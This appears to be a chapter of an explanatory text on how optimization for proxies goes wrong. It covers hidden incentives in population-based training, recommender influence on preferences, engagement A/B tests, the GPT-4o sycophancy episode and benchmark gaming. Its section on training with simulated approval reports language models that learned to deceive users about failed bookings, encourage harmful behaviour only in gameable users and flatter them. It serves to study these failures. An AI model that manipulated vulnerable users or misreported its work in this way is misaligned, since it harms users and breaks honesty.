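Their first learner has no inputs and consists of two numbers, its guesses for two random quantities that both average zero, so zero is the best guess for each. But if one of the guesses goes above 0.5, the other quantity stops varying on the next step. This adds at least 0.25 to the current expected squared error and removes the other quantity's variance from the later error. Ordinary gradient descent, which only reduces the current error, almost never pushes that guess above 0.5.

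The second learner is a single number that sets its probability of defecting in a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always adds half a point in the current round and subtracts a full point in the next. The researchers set the algorithm to count only the current reward, so it should learn to defect, and it does when run by itself.

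They then added an outer loop called *population-based training*, which trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, learners often began to guess above 0.5 in the first test and to cooperate in the second. Shorter copying intervals made this more common.

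Under these payoffs, a learner that steadily cooperates with probability q receives an average reward of (q − 1)/2 per round. Its own updates lower q, because defecting gives a higher immediate reward. But the outer loop compares learners and copies those that score better, which tend to have a higher q because their current round more often follows a cooperative one.

The reward and the instruction to ignore the future did not change. The only addition was a procedure that compares scores and copies the winners, so the long-term incentive acted through that procedure. The learner was a single number and could not represent the incentive.

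A learning algorithm can reveal a hidden incentive even without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues also tested Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how much each action earns, again set to ignore future rewards. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time with no outer loop. Because it usually repeated its last move, it tended to be cooperating when it received the benefits of having cooperated before, and it credited those benefits to the current move.

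The researchers proposed a remedy, *context swapping*, which moves the learners between copies of the environment so that a different learner collects the benefit of each cooperative action. It brought the results of both tests close to those obtained without an outer loop, though in the hardest setting learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

In a third experiment, a small neural network recommended articles to simulated readers. Readers became more interested in whatever topic it placed at the top, and they used the service more if they liked what they saw. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but readers' interests changed faster and further, and the audience narrowed faster. Typically only one type of reader remained after a few hundred steps. Among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, those trained this way caused more change than equally accurate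 ones that were not. Context swapping did not work well in this experiment.

This simulation shows that a different outer loop can make the same model, with the same score, change readers' interests more. It doesn't show how easily real readers change, because the researchers built the shifting interests into it. A company adds a similar outer loop when it trains a chatbot only on immediate ratings, then keeps whichever version retains the most users over a month. But the company compares far fewer versions than population-based training does, so the selection pressure may be much weaker.

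### Do recommenders change people's preferences?

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) offers a way to estimate such effects before launch. It fits a model of how users choose and how their preferences change, then uses the model to predict how a given recommender would shift those preferences. It compares the predicted preferences with "safe" reference points, such as the preferences users started with or those they would develop if recommendations were random. In simulations, penalising recommenders for moving preferences away from these reference points kept preferences much closer to them. Nobody can observe preferences directly, however, so researchers can check the model's predictions about behaviour but not the preferences it infers.

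A lasting change in someone's feed may not mean that their tastes have changed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), which draws on a field experiment, describes a recommender that underestimates how much a user likes some category. It rarely shows the category, so the user has few chances to click on it and correct the estimate. A temporary campaign that promotes the category produces new clicks, the recommender updates its estimate, and the feed stays different after the campaign ends.

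Users can also resist a recommender's influence. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models people who notice that recommendations have changed their opinions and respond by clicking less. Krueger and colleagues' simulated readers could not respond this way, although they could stop using the service.

Training a recommender on users' own signals removes one source of error, the learned reward model, but does not rule out gaming. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) argues that this training reduces the risk, because a reward model has errors to exploit and users' signals reflect their real preferences. In live tests, direct feedback raised watch time by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% for the reward model. But watch time is a proxy, and a recommender that raised it by changing people's preferences would pass the same test.

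### Training on simulated approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies training on feedback like the thumbs-up signal that OpenAI used for GPT-4o, but with language models playing the users. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to behave safely, and gave it four tasks.

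| Task | Situation | What training strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user feels drawn to something harmful, such as drugs or theft | Encouraging it |
| Booking assistance | The booking tool fails, and the user cannot see this | Claiming success, or talking the user out of booking |
| Action advice | A user is unsure about trying something harmful | Leaving out the risks |
| Political questions | A user's question reveals their views | Strong agreement, even with extreme views |

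In most tasks, another copy of the same small Llama model played the user and rated replies from 1 to 10. GPT-4o-mini played this role in the action-advice task, where the smaller model wasn't realistic enough. In each round, the top sixteenth of conversations served as examples to imitate and the bottom sixteenth as examples to avoid. Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds and grew more extreme. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

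At first, all the simulated users were *gameable*, meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. In the therapy conversations, the researchers then added users who rated such replies badly. Notes at the start of each conversation described gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the rest appropriate advice.

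A simple example helps explain why such a small minority is enough. Suppose a harmful reply gains one rating point with a gameable user and loses one with anyone else. If the model responds to everyone the same way, harmful replies raise the average rating only when more than half of users are gameable. But if the model can identify gameable users from some cue, giving harmful replies only to them raises the average however few there are.

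The cue doesn't have to mention gullibility. In follow-up experiments with an even mix of users, one version distinguished them only by favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The model learned harmful behaviour faster from these colours than from notes about gullibility. In another version, conversations began identically, and the model had to infer the type of user from later messages. It often got this wrong, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.

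One of the two main remedies Williams and colleagues tried was mixing standard safety data into the training material. Even when this data made up 75% of the material, it did little to reduce harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. These benchmarks were already poor at detecting the harmful behaviour. A model trained with users of whom 2% were gameable scored about the same on them as the original model.

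The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each update. This often helped, but not reliably. In therapy talk and political questions, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that got through. In booking assistance, the model stopped lying about bookings, but training then strengthened another high-scoring behaviour, steering users away from booking at all. The filter seldom caught this.

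### Habit or pursuit of approval?

These results fit two accounts of the trained model. It may have learned habits, such as encouraging people whose notes describe them as dependent, or it may be an optimizing model that predicts which reply will win approval and chooses that one. The Meta chatbot's goodbyes look like a habit, since a farewell is unlikely to please someone who is typing gibberish.

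Williams and colleagues' model is harder to judge. When they asked it to reason before answering, it wrote in one plan that it should validate a user's beliefs about methamphetamine to "keep him coming back to therapy". That sounds strategic, but the prompt had repeatedly told the model to question its motives, and such written reasoning may not reflect what produces the answer. Most of the reasoning justified harmful advice as good for the user, even when the advice could not have been good for them.

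In one extreme case, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill the user, and he had always opposed taking it. Only one of 20 replies advised against the drug. A model pursuing approval would seem to have little reason to recommend it, which favours the habit account. But in the notes, he also treated the therapist's words as absolute truth, so persuading him might have earned approval.

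A better test would separate the cue from the approval. In the colour experiment, loving red and rewarding harmful advice always went together. Researchers could tell the trained model that a new user loves red but gives high ratings only for frank warnings. A model with a habit tied to red would still give encouragement, while one pursuing approval would switch to warnings.

Switching alone wouldn't be conclusive, because a model that simply adapts to what it reads about a user would switch too. Stronger evidence would be the model finding ways to raise its ratings that training had never rewarded, such as asking satisfied users to rate it and distracting annoyed ones from the rating button. Turner's definition of a reward optimizer suggests another test, in which the model chooses between completing the task without a rating and getting a top rating without completing the task. A model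 that reliably chooses the rating is a reward optimizer by his definition, even if it does no explicit search.

### What simulated users leave open

Williams and colleagues did not train on real users. Doing so would be expensive, and encouraging vulnerable people to harm themselves would be unethical. They acknowledge that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails and harmful choices that always turn out well for the user in the short term.

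Simulated users also differ from people. In conversations with humans, models are more sycophantic than their users, but *PRISM-X* (2026) found the reverse with simulated users, who agreed heavily from their first reply. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that results can depend on small details of the simulator's prompt. Telling simulated users to be less polite moved 11 of 18 tasks to a different difficulty category. A model trained with users like these may win approval more easily than it would from people, or learn to exploit quirks that people don't have.

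The clean division between gameable users and others is also doubtful. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found that people's susceptibility varied with how a model framed its messages, and that appeals to authority and emotion had the strongest effects. If so, a model might learn to recognize vulnerable moments as well as vulnerable people, and many more users would be exposed at some point. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) also studied people, in the US, the UK and India, but it measured models' influence on them and did not train models on their feedback.

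Developers are building more realistic simulators of people. *SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026) based a simulator on 516 psychotherapy cases and used it to uncover safety failures in long conversations with vulnerable users. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) used logs from 2.5 million users of a Chinese-language platform to build a simulator for reinforcement learning. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained models that compete for simulated audiences. A simulator that reproduces people's responses more faithfully would also reproduce their weaknesses, which training could then exploit.

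In a live test, Han and colleagues showed that feedback from real users can strengthen a pointless habit, but they did not look for targeted harm. Hearts are also a milder signal than approval from someone in a crisis. It is still unknown how many real users reward harmful replies, whether a model can identify those users from their conversations, and whether the other objectives in commercial training are strong enough to stop it from learning to treat them differently.

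## What happens when companies tune AI products for engagement?

Training shapes how a model responds, but a company still has to decide which model, prompt or screen layout to give its users. Large online companies often decide with *A/B tests*. They randomly assign users to the current product or a changed version, compare the two groups on a chosen measure, and keep the version that does better. They then test the next change against that version. Repeating this many times optimizes the product for the chosen measure, which is often engagement, or how much people use the product.

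### Bad search results that looked like progress

In an A/B test, the groups differ only by chance and by the change being tested, so if the gap between their results is too large to be chance, the change caused it. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a Microsoft test of six designs for a house-search box on a property website. Microsoft earned a fee when visitors clicked through to a partner site, so the team compared average revenue per user. The best design raised that revenue by almost 10%.

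An A/B test shows whether a change moved a measure, but not whether the measure is a good one. In one experiment on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, a bug gave some users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user rose by more than 30%. Bing's executives judged the company's progress by its share of queries and its revenue, so by those standards the bug looked like an improvement. People who couldn't find what they wanted searched again, and they clicked on more ads because the ads looked more useful compared with the poor results.

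Kohavi and colleagues expected such gains to be temporary, since dissatisfied users would eventually move to a competitor. To find a better measure, they split the number of monthly queries into three factors:

- **Users per month.** The design of the experiment fixes this number, so it can't tell the two versions apart.
- **Queries per session.** More queries may mean that the search engine is failing people, but fewer may mean that they are giving up.
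- **Sessions per user.** Satisfied people come back more often, so a search engine should try to raise this number.

Bing made sessions per user a key part of its criterion for judging experiments. This metric still measures engagement, but it should be harder to raise with a frustrating product.

High revenue doesn't always come at users' expense. Kohavi's book *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* describes a new layout for the titles of Bing's ads that raised revenue so much that it set off an automatic alert, which usually means there is a serious bug. This time the increase was real. Revenue rose by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the US alone, with no significant harm to the main measures of user experience. Nobody could have told from revenue alone whether the cause was an improvement or a bug.

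### Why winners look better than they are

Even with a good measure, changes that win A/B tests tend to be less effective than they appear, because they win partly by luck. This is the regressional variant of the Goodhart effect. Luck matters more when few changes work, and Kohavi and colleagues report that only a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the measure they were meant to improve.

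Suppose a team tests 900 changes. A third of them raise engagement by exactly 1%, and the rest have no effect. Each test has a random error with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, and the team ships every change that appears to gain more than 0.98%, a common threshold for statistical significance. About 155 of the useful changes pass, along with about 15 of the useless ones. The 170 shipped changes have an average measured gain of about 1.4%, but their true average gain is about 0.9%.

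The winners still raise engagement, so this bias doesn't hurt anyone by itself. It does harm when a team weighs a gain against a known drawback. A team that would accept more intrusive notifications for a gain of 1.4% but not for 0.9% will accept them too often. Testing the winners again on new users removes the bias, because the first test's luck doesn't affect the new results. Microsoft repeated its test of the ad titles several times over a long period.

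### When people use a product more and benefit less

Sessions per user is a good measure for a search engine because people usually arrive with a task and return if the engine helped. People open a social media feed for other reasons, including habit. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a user whose impulsive choices differ from their considered ones.

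In a model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a user sees a series of posts or videos. Each item is worth v on average to the user's considered self, until that self has had enough. After each item, the considered self still wants more with probability q. Viewing an item also means giving up whatever else the user could be doing, which has value W. But with probability p, an item appeals to impulse so strongly that the user goes straight to the next one without deciding. They call p the content's *moreishness*.

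A session therefore has two phases. In the first, the user still benefits, and this lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. In the second, the user has had enough but impulse keeps them there for another p/(1 − p) items, each of which costs them W. Adding the phases together gives:

- expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
- expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In the table below, W is 1 and q is 0.8. In one case, each item's value stays at 2 as the content becomes more moreish. In the other, more moreish content is also better, and each item's value is 2 + 0.8p.

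| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Benefit if value stays at 2 | Benefit if value rises too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 | 3.3 |

In the first case, sessions double in length while the benefit falls to nothing. If p rises any further, the average visit does the user more harm than good, and the user stops visiting. A company tracking session length would see steady growth until the user suddenly left. In the second case, use and benefit rise together at first and diverge later, as proxy and goal do in an over-optimization curve.

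Session lengths are the same in both cases, so a company can't use them to tell the cases apart. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company wants to help its users. It harms them by inferring that they want whatever they keep consuming, like a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips because the guests emptied it.

The model depends on some debatable assumptions. It treats the considered self's preferences as the real ones, so it gives impulsive enjoyment no weight. It also assumes that users can predict, on average, how much a visit will benefit them. People who underestimate their own impulsiveness might keep visiting long after the benefit has turned negative, so their eventual departure would do less to restrain the company.

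Some experimental evidence supports the idea that heavy use can bring little benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues cite studies that got people to stop using social media. The participants did not appear less happy afterwards, and some appeared happier.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether engagement reflects considered preferences by surveying 806 Twitter users in the US over two weeks in February 2023. Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting how users would engage with them, for example by replying or by lingering for two minutes. Its internal tests had shown that people spent more time on the site with this ranking than with a chronological feed.

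For each participant, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. A browser extension hid the page during collection. Participants then rated the tweets in random order, saying how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

Participants slightly preferred the tweets chosen for engagement, by 0.06 standard deviations. On a normal curve, that is like moving from the 50th to the 52nd percentile. But among political tweets, they valued the ones chosen for engagement less, by 0.18 standard deviations. The tweets chosen for engagement expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. They were also more hostile towards political opponents, and participants felt worse about those opponents after reading them. However,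 participants also felt slightly happier.

On average, engagement was a weak guide to what these people wanted, and for one important kind of content, they tended to engage more with what they wanted less. This fits Kleinberg and colleagues' point that a measure can work for some content on a platform and fail for other content.

Milli and colleagues also built each person a feed of the ten tweets they most wanted to see, out of roughly 20 they had rated. It contained less anger and partisanship, almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. What people say they want is a proxy too, and selecting for it may give them a more one-sided view of politics. However, the researchers had only those 20 or so tweets per person to choose from, and the ranking algorithm had picked about half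 of them for engagement.

It is also unclear whether these effects last, because participants rated individual tweets immediately after reading them. Milli and colleagues point to experiments by Guess and colleagues (2023), who measured the effect of Facebook's and Instagram's ranking algorithms over up to three months and found no significant effect on hostility between political camps. Those experiments couldn't detect slower changes, such as writers learning to produce angrier posts because angry posts spread.

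### Chai's retention experiments

A company can have a chatbot write many replies to the same message and select the most engaging one, whereas a feed can only choose among posts that people have already written. Chai Research did this early on. Its app offers chatbot characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes how the company tuned these chatbots to keep people talking and coming back.

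Chai judged replies by signs of engagement that its app already recorded, such as whether the user kept talking or pressed a button to get a different reply. Paying people to rate replies would have been slow and expensive. The researchers trained small reward models to predict these signs of engagement. Whenever a user sent a message, the chatbot wrote four replies, and the app sent the one the reward model scored highest.

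This is best-of-n selection with n = 4, and it worked better when the reward model was trained on more data. A reward model trained on 24 million examples made conversations about 50% longer than having none. Choosing among 16 replies instead of four lengthened them by roughly another 14% but took more computing power. Generating more replies can also slow the chatbot down. Each second of delay that the researchers added shortened conversations by about 3%, so engagement does respond to real faults in a product, such as slowness.

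The researchers then assigned new users to different versions of the chatbot for 30 days and compared each version with the same chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The fewest people returned to the version with the longest conversations. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, so the gap between the first two versions is suggestive but not conclusive. Some replies may keep people typing without giving them a reason to return. Dissatisfaction seems to have been the better guide here, as it was for Bing, where extra queries were a sign of failure.

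The reward model only chose among replies written by GPT-J, an open language model, so GPT-J could not have learned the goal of prolonging conversations. Choosing among its replies was enough to make conversations longer.

Irvine and colleagues treated engagement and entertainment as the critical properties of a social chatbot and did not measure how the app affected people's lives. A user who returns on day 30 raises measured retention, whether they came back because the characters are fun or because the characters have replaced their friends.

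### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had far more users than Chai when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company's first account of the episode, says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI began rolling out the update on April 24 and finished the next day.

The new signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks was one of several changes. Others involved the chatbot's memory of past conversations and its access to fresher data. According to OpenAI's second account, each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

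Adding a useful reward signal can still lead to sycophancy if it weakens the main signal too much. Suppose a flattering reply scores one point lower than a frank one on the main signal but three points higher on user feedback. If feedback carries 10% of the total weight and the main signal carries the rest, the flattering reply scores 0.6 points lower overall, so training discourages flattery. At 30%, it scores 0.2 points higher, and training encourages flattery.

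OpenAI's checks before launch did not catch the problem. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no launch test measured it. Expert testers were more worried about the model's tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. Despite some testers' unease, OpenAI launched the update because the users who tried it had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

The A/B test was a poor safeguard partly because it relied on the same kind of evidence as the training. OpenAI judged the test by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If people click thumbs-up on flattery, a flattering model will score better in both training and the test. The expert testers were useful because their judgments didn't come from this user feedback.

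After launch, the model complimented people, but OpenAI says it also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

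Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* summarizes a later New York Times investigation, for which reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The investigation found that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about the model, but was overruled when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. OpenAI's earlier accounts had put more weight on whether users liked the update, a different measure that also favoured the launch.

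The investigation also suggests that the problem began before the April update. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that in March, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who described incredible conversations with ChatGPT and said that it understood them. Undoing the April update could not have fixed whatever was already happening in those conversations.

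The company remained interested in engagement after the episode. The Decoder, drawing on the same investigation, reports that OpenAI's head of product declared a "Code Orange" in October 2025 because of competitive pressure. It says the newer model, GPT-5, wasn't connecting with users emotionally enough, and the company wanted to raise the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A company can reach such a target by making its product more useful or by making users more emotionally attached to it, and the target gives staff no reason to prefer one over the other.

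### What agreeable advice does to people

If users reward flattery, it matters whether flattery harms them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how common flattery is. They gave 11 leading models 2,000 posts in which people described a dispute and asked an online forum whether they were in the wrong. The forum had ruled against the writer every time, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. The models had to choose between two verdicts, so the figure is weak evidence of how they would respond in a normal conversation, where they might give more qualified advice.

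The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In the first two, participants imagined being in a dispute where the forum had judged them at fault, then read a reply that either supported them or agreed with the forum. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how much the agreeable replies changed participants' answers on a seven-point scale, compared with the disagreeing ones.

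| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with the reply's tone varied | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, with the stated source varied | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own past conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Making amends included apologizing, improving the situation or changing one's own behaviour. The effects were smaller but still clear when people discussed their own lives. Neither a warm, human-like tone nor telling participants that a person had written the reply made a significant difference to either outcome. So a company probably couldn't remove the effect by making its chatbot sound colder or labelling its advice as AI-generated.

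People also preferred the agreeable chatbot. In the live experiment, participants rated its answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, the preprint of the same work). Companies use signals like these to train models and choose between them. Participants also described the agreeable chatbot as objective about as often as the disagreeing one, which suggests that many could not tell it was flattering them.

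The live experiment compared a chatbot told to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable with one told to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. It therefore measured the difference between being supported and being condemned. Results for a neutral chatbot would probably fall somewhere in between, so the harm from flattery alone is likely smaller than the differences in the table. The preference for the agreeable chatbot may also partly reflect a dislike of being scolded.

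The live experiment also lacked an outside judgment of who was right. Some participants may have been blameless, and so correct to feel more in the right. The first two experiments used disputes with a verdict, but participants only imagined being at fault. None of the three followed people long enough to see whether they apologized.

### Heavy use and wellbeing

The effects of a single conversation may differ from those of months of daily use. MIT Media Lab, which studied ChatGPT use with OpenAI, found that people who used chatbots longer each day had worse outcomes. Negative effects were also more likely among people who tend to form strong attachments in relationships, and among those who saw the AI as a friend who could fit into their personal lives.

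These are correlations. Heavy use may make people feel worse, but people who already feel bad may also use chatbots more. If heavy use causes the harm, a company that tunes its product for engagement adds to that harm whenever it raises daily use. If unhappy people simply turn to chatbots more often, the extra use could be harmless or even comforting.

A company could find out how tuning for engagement affects its users by measuring their wellbeing in the tests it already runs. Chai assigned thousands of new users to more and less engaging versions of the same chatbot and followed them for 30 days. If it had also asked them at the start and end how lonely they felt, it could have compared the groups to estimate how the extra engagement affected their loneliness.

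## Does the machine learning field as a whole optimize for benchmark scores?

The machine learning field as a whole acts as an optimization process for scores on *benchmarks*, public sets of tasks with a shared scoring rule. Many groups try different methods, researchers rank the resulting models by score, and the groups at the top find it easier to publish, raise money and attract imitators. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) write in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that benchmarks heavily influence research directions and funding decisions.

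The field optimizes for benchmark scores much more slowly than gradient descent optimizes a model, which may take many thousands of steps in one training run. A research group that tries a new method may wait weeks for a single score, and the score doesn't show which part of the method helped. There are also few trials. Singh and colleagues counted 243 models on one major leaderboard between January 2024 and April 2025. Picking the best of 243 amounts to about 8 bits of selection, less than picking the best of 10,000 chatbot answers. But each generation of models builds on the winners of the last, so selection accumulates over the years.

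The field also relies on human judgement. Unlike gradient descent, researchers can distrust a high score, ask for a second test or abandon a benchmark. But they can also work out what a benchmark rewards and deliberately aim for it.

### Twenty-seven tries at one leaderboard

On Chatbot Arena, anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. LMArena, which runs the site, turns the votes into chess-like ratings. A model rated 20 points above another wins about 53% of the votes between them.

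Singh and colleagues found that some companies were testing several private versions of a model on the site without having to publish all the scores. They counted 27 such versions from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, or 43 including a separate leaderboard for models that read images. The version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* published at the NeurIPS conference attributes the 27 to "one provider".

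If all 27 versions were equally good, their ratings would still differ because each is based on a limited number of votes. The highest rating would on average be 2.0 standard deviations above that version's true rating, so a company that published only the highest would report a score inflated by chance. Choosing one of 27 is only 4.75 bits of selection.

To measure how much picking the best of several submissions can raise a score, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 21 points either way, and four other models ranked between them. If those are the usual 95% margins, the standard deviation is about 11 points, and the best of 27 such submissions would be expected to score about 21 points above their average.

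LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* does not dispute the count of 27. It says that large labs submit more models because they develop more, and that any developer may test several. But it estimates that luck adds only about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. That implies a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the best of 27 would gain about 10 points. The two estimates may differ because of the number of votes, since more votes mean less noise.

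Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain, but their paper gives conflicting figures, about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena objects in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the result depends entirely on how much variation the researchers chose to simulate. The small experiment with identical models is better evidence.

The advantage also fades as people vote on the released model. If the site pools all votes equally, 10 points gained by luck in the first 3,000 votes shrink to 5 after another 3,000. LMArena said that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, the site would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes.

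But versions of a model usually differ. Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. LMArena argues in its note that choosing the better version doesn't distort the results, because a benchmark should help people find the best model. This is a fair reply if Arena votes measure what users need. But if a version wins because it suits the habits of Arena voters, new votes from the same kind of voter won't remove its advantage.

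Llama 4 shows how that can happen. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, quotes a statement in which LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena added the publicly released version and changed its policy. In its first response to the paper, LMArena stressed that it publishes scores only for released models. This disappointed Willison, who thought it missed the point that developers could try dozens of versions and release whichever scored best.

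Testing many versions also gives developers more data. When Singh and colleagues went from testing one version to three, the share of Arena prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. They then found that raising Arena data from zero to 70% of the training mix increased a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't measure gains among human voters. Many of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

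### Why repeated testing did little harm for years

Researchers had long worried that a whole field could fit its methods to one test set. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this for two image-recognition benchmarks that had been heavily used for almost a decade. They built new test sets by following the original procedures as closely as they could. If years of tuning had fitted models to the old images, accuracy should have fallen on the new ones, and fallen most for recent models, which had been through the most tuning.

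Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new ImageNet images than on the old ones, but recent models lost slightly less than older ones. AlexNet, an early neural network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, while the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Across all the models, each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one, and the ranking hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that their new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate images, accuracy nearly matched the original scores.

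Data from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, allow a broader check. Entrants can submit many times and see their score on one part of the test data, but Kaggle picks the winner by scores on a hidden part. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues examined 120 competitions in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* and found that visible and hidden scores usually agreed closely. Even among top entries, any overfitting typically lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Most of the exceptions were competitions with unusual data, such as one with only 90 visible test examples and another whose data all came from seven people.

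The size of the test set explains much of this. The accuracy-scored competition with the most submissions had 35,247 of them and about 249,000 visible examples. With that many examples, the score of an entry that is right half the time varies by chance with a standard deviation of only 0.1 points. The luckiest of 35,247 equally good, independent entries would gain about 0.4 points. With 90 examples, the standard deviation is over 5 points, and the luckiest of just 27 such entries would gain more than 10.

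Competitors in these studies learned about the hidden answers only through their scores. Each submission gave them a little information, but the test set was usually large enough that the scores remained reliable.

### When the test gets into the training data

Language models learn from huge amounts of web text, which may include benchmark questions and their answers. Researchers call this *contamination*. It can let gradient descent fit a model directly to the test, which the slow cycle of publishing and copying could hardly do. *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes that removing exact copies doesn't prevent contamination, because a paraphrase or a dataset derived from the benchmark can contain the same information.

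Developers can also prepare a model for a type of test without showing it any of the actual questions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 models from before and after November 2023, when developers were starting to describe such practices. Among models trained with the same amount of computing power, the newer ones scored 7 points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. When the researchers gave every model the same extra practice on similar tasks, the newer models' lead shrank to about half a point on each test.

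Memorized answers probably don't explain the lead. On two other benchmarks, newer models had no clear advantage until Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the questions as multiple choice. The researchers don't consider this kind of preparation cheating, and a model that handles multiple-choice questions well has learned something. But someone comparing scores across years could mistake familiarity with the format for a better way of building models.

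Outright contamination is also appearing in recent models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers let each model keep writing after answering a benchmark question, then checked whether it reproduced other questions from the same test word for word, along with their answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and copied a typo from one of the reference solutions.

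Marking every reproduced item as wrong lowered ERNIE's average across 20 benchmark entries from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first to last of the four models. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base lost 5.0 points, and the other two lost 1.5 and 1.3. This correction may be too harsh, since a model could have solved some leaked problems anyway, or too lenient, since it misses anything the model memorized but did not write out exactly.

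Some models seem to have information about grading rules that nobody gave them. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach without specifying how high or low each voice may go. When the researchers asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions, it included all four ranges that the hidden test checks. An automatic judge found signs of such information on 14.3% of tasks when this model was working normally, compared with 1.6% for Kimi-K3.

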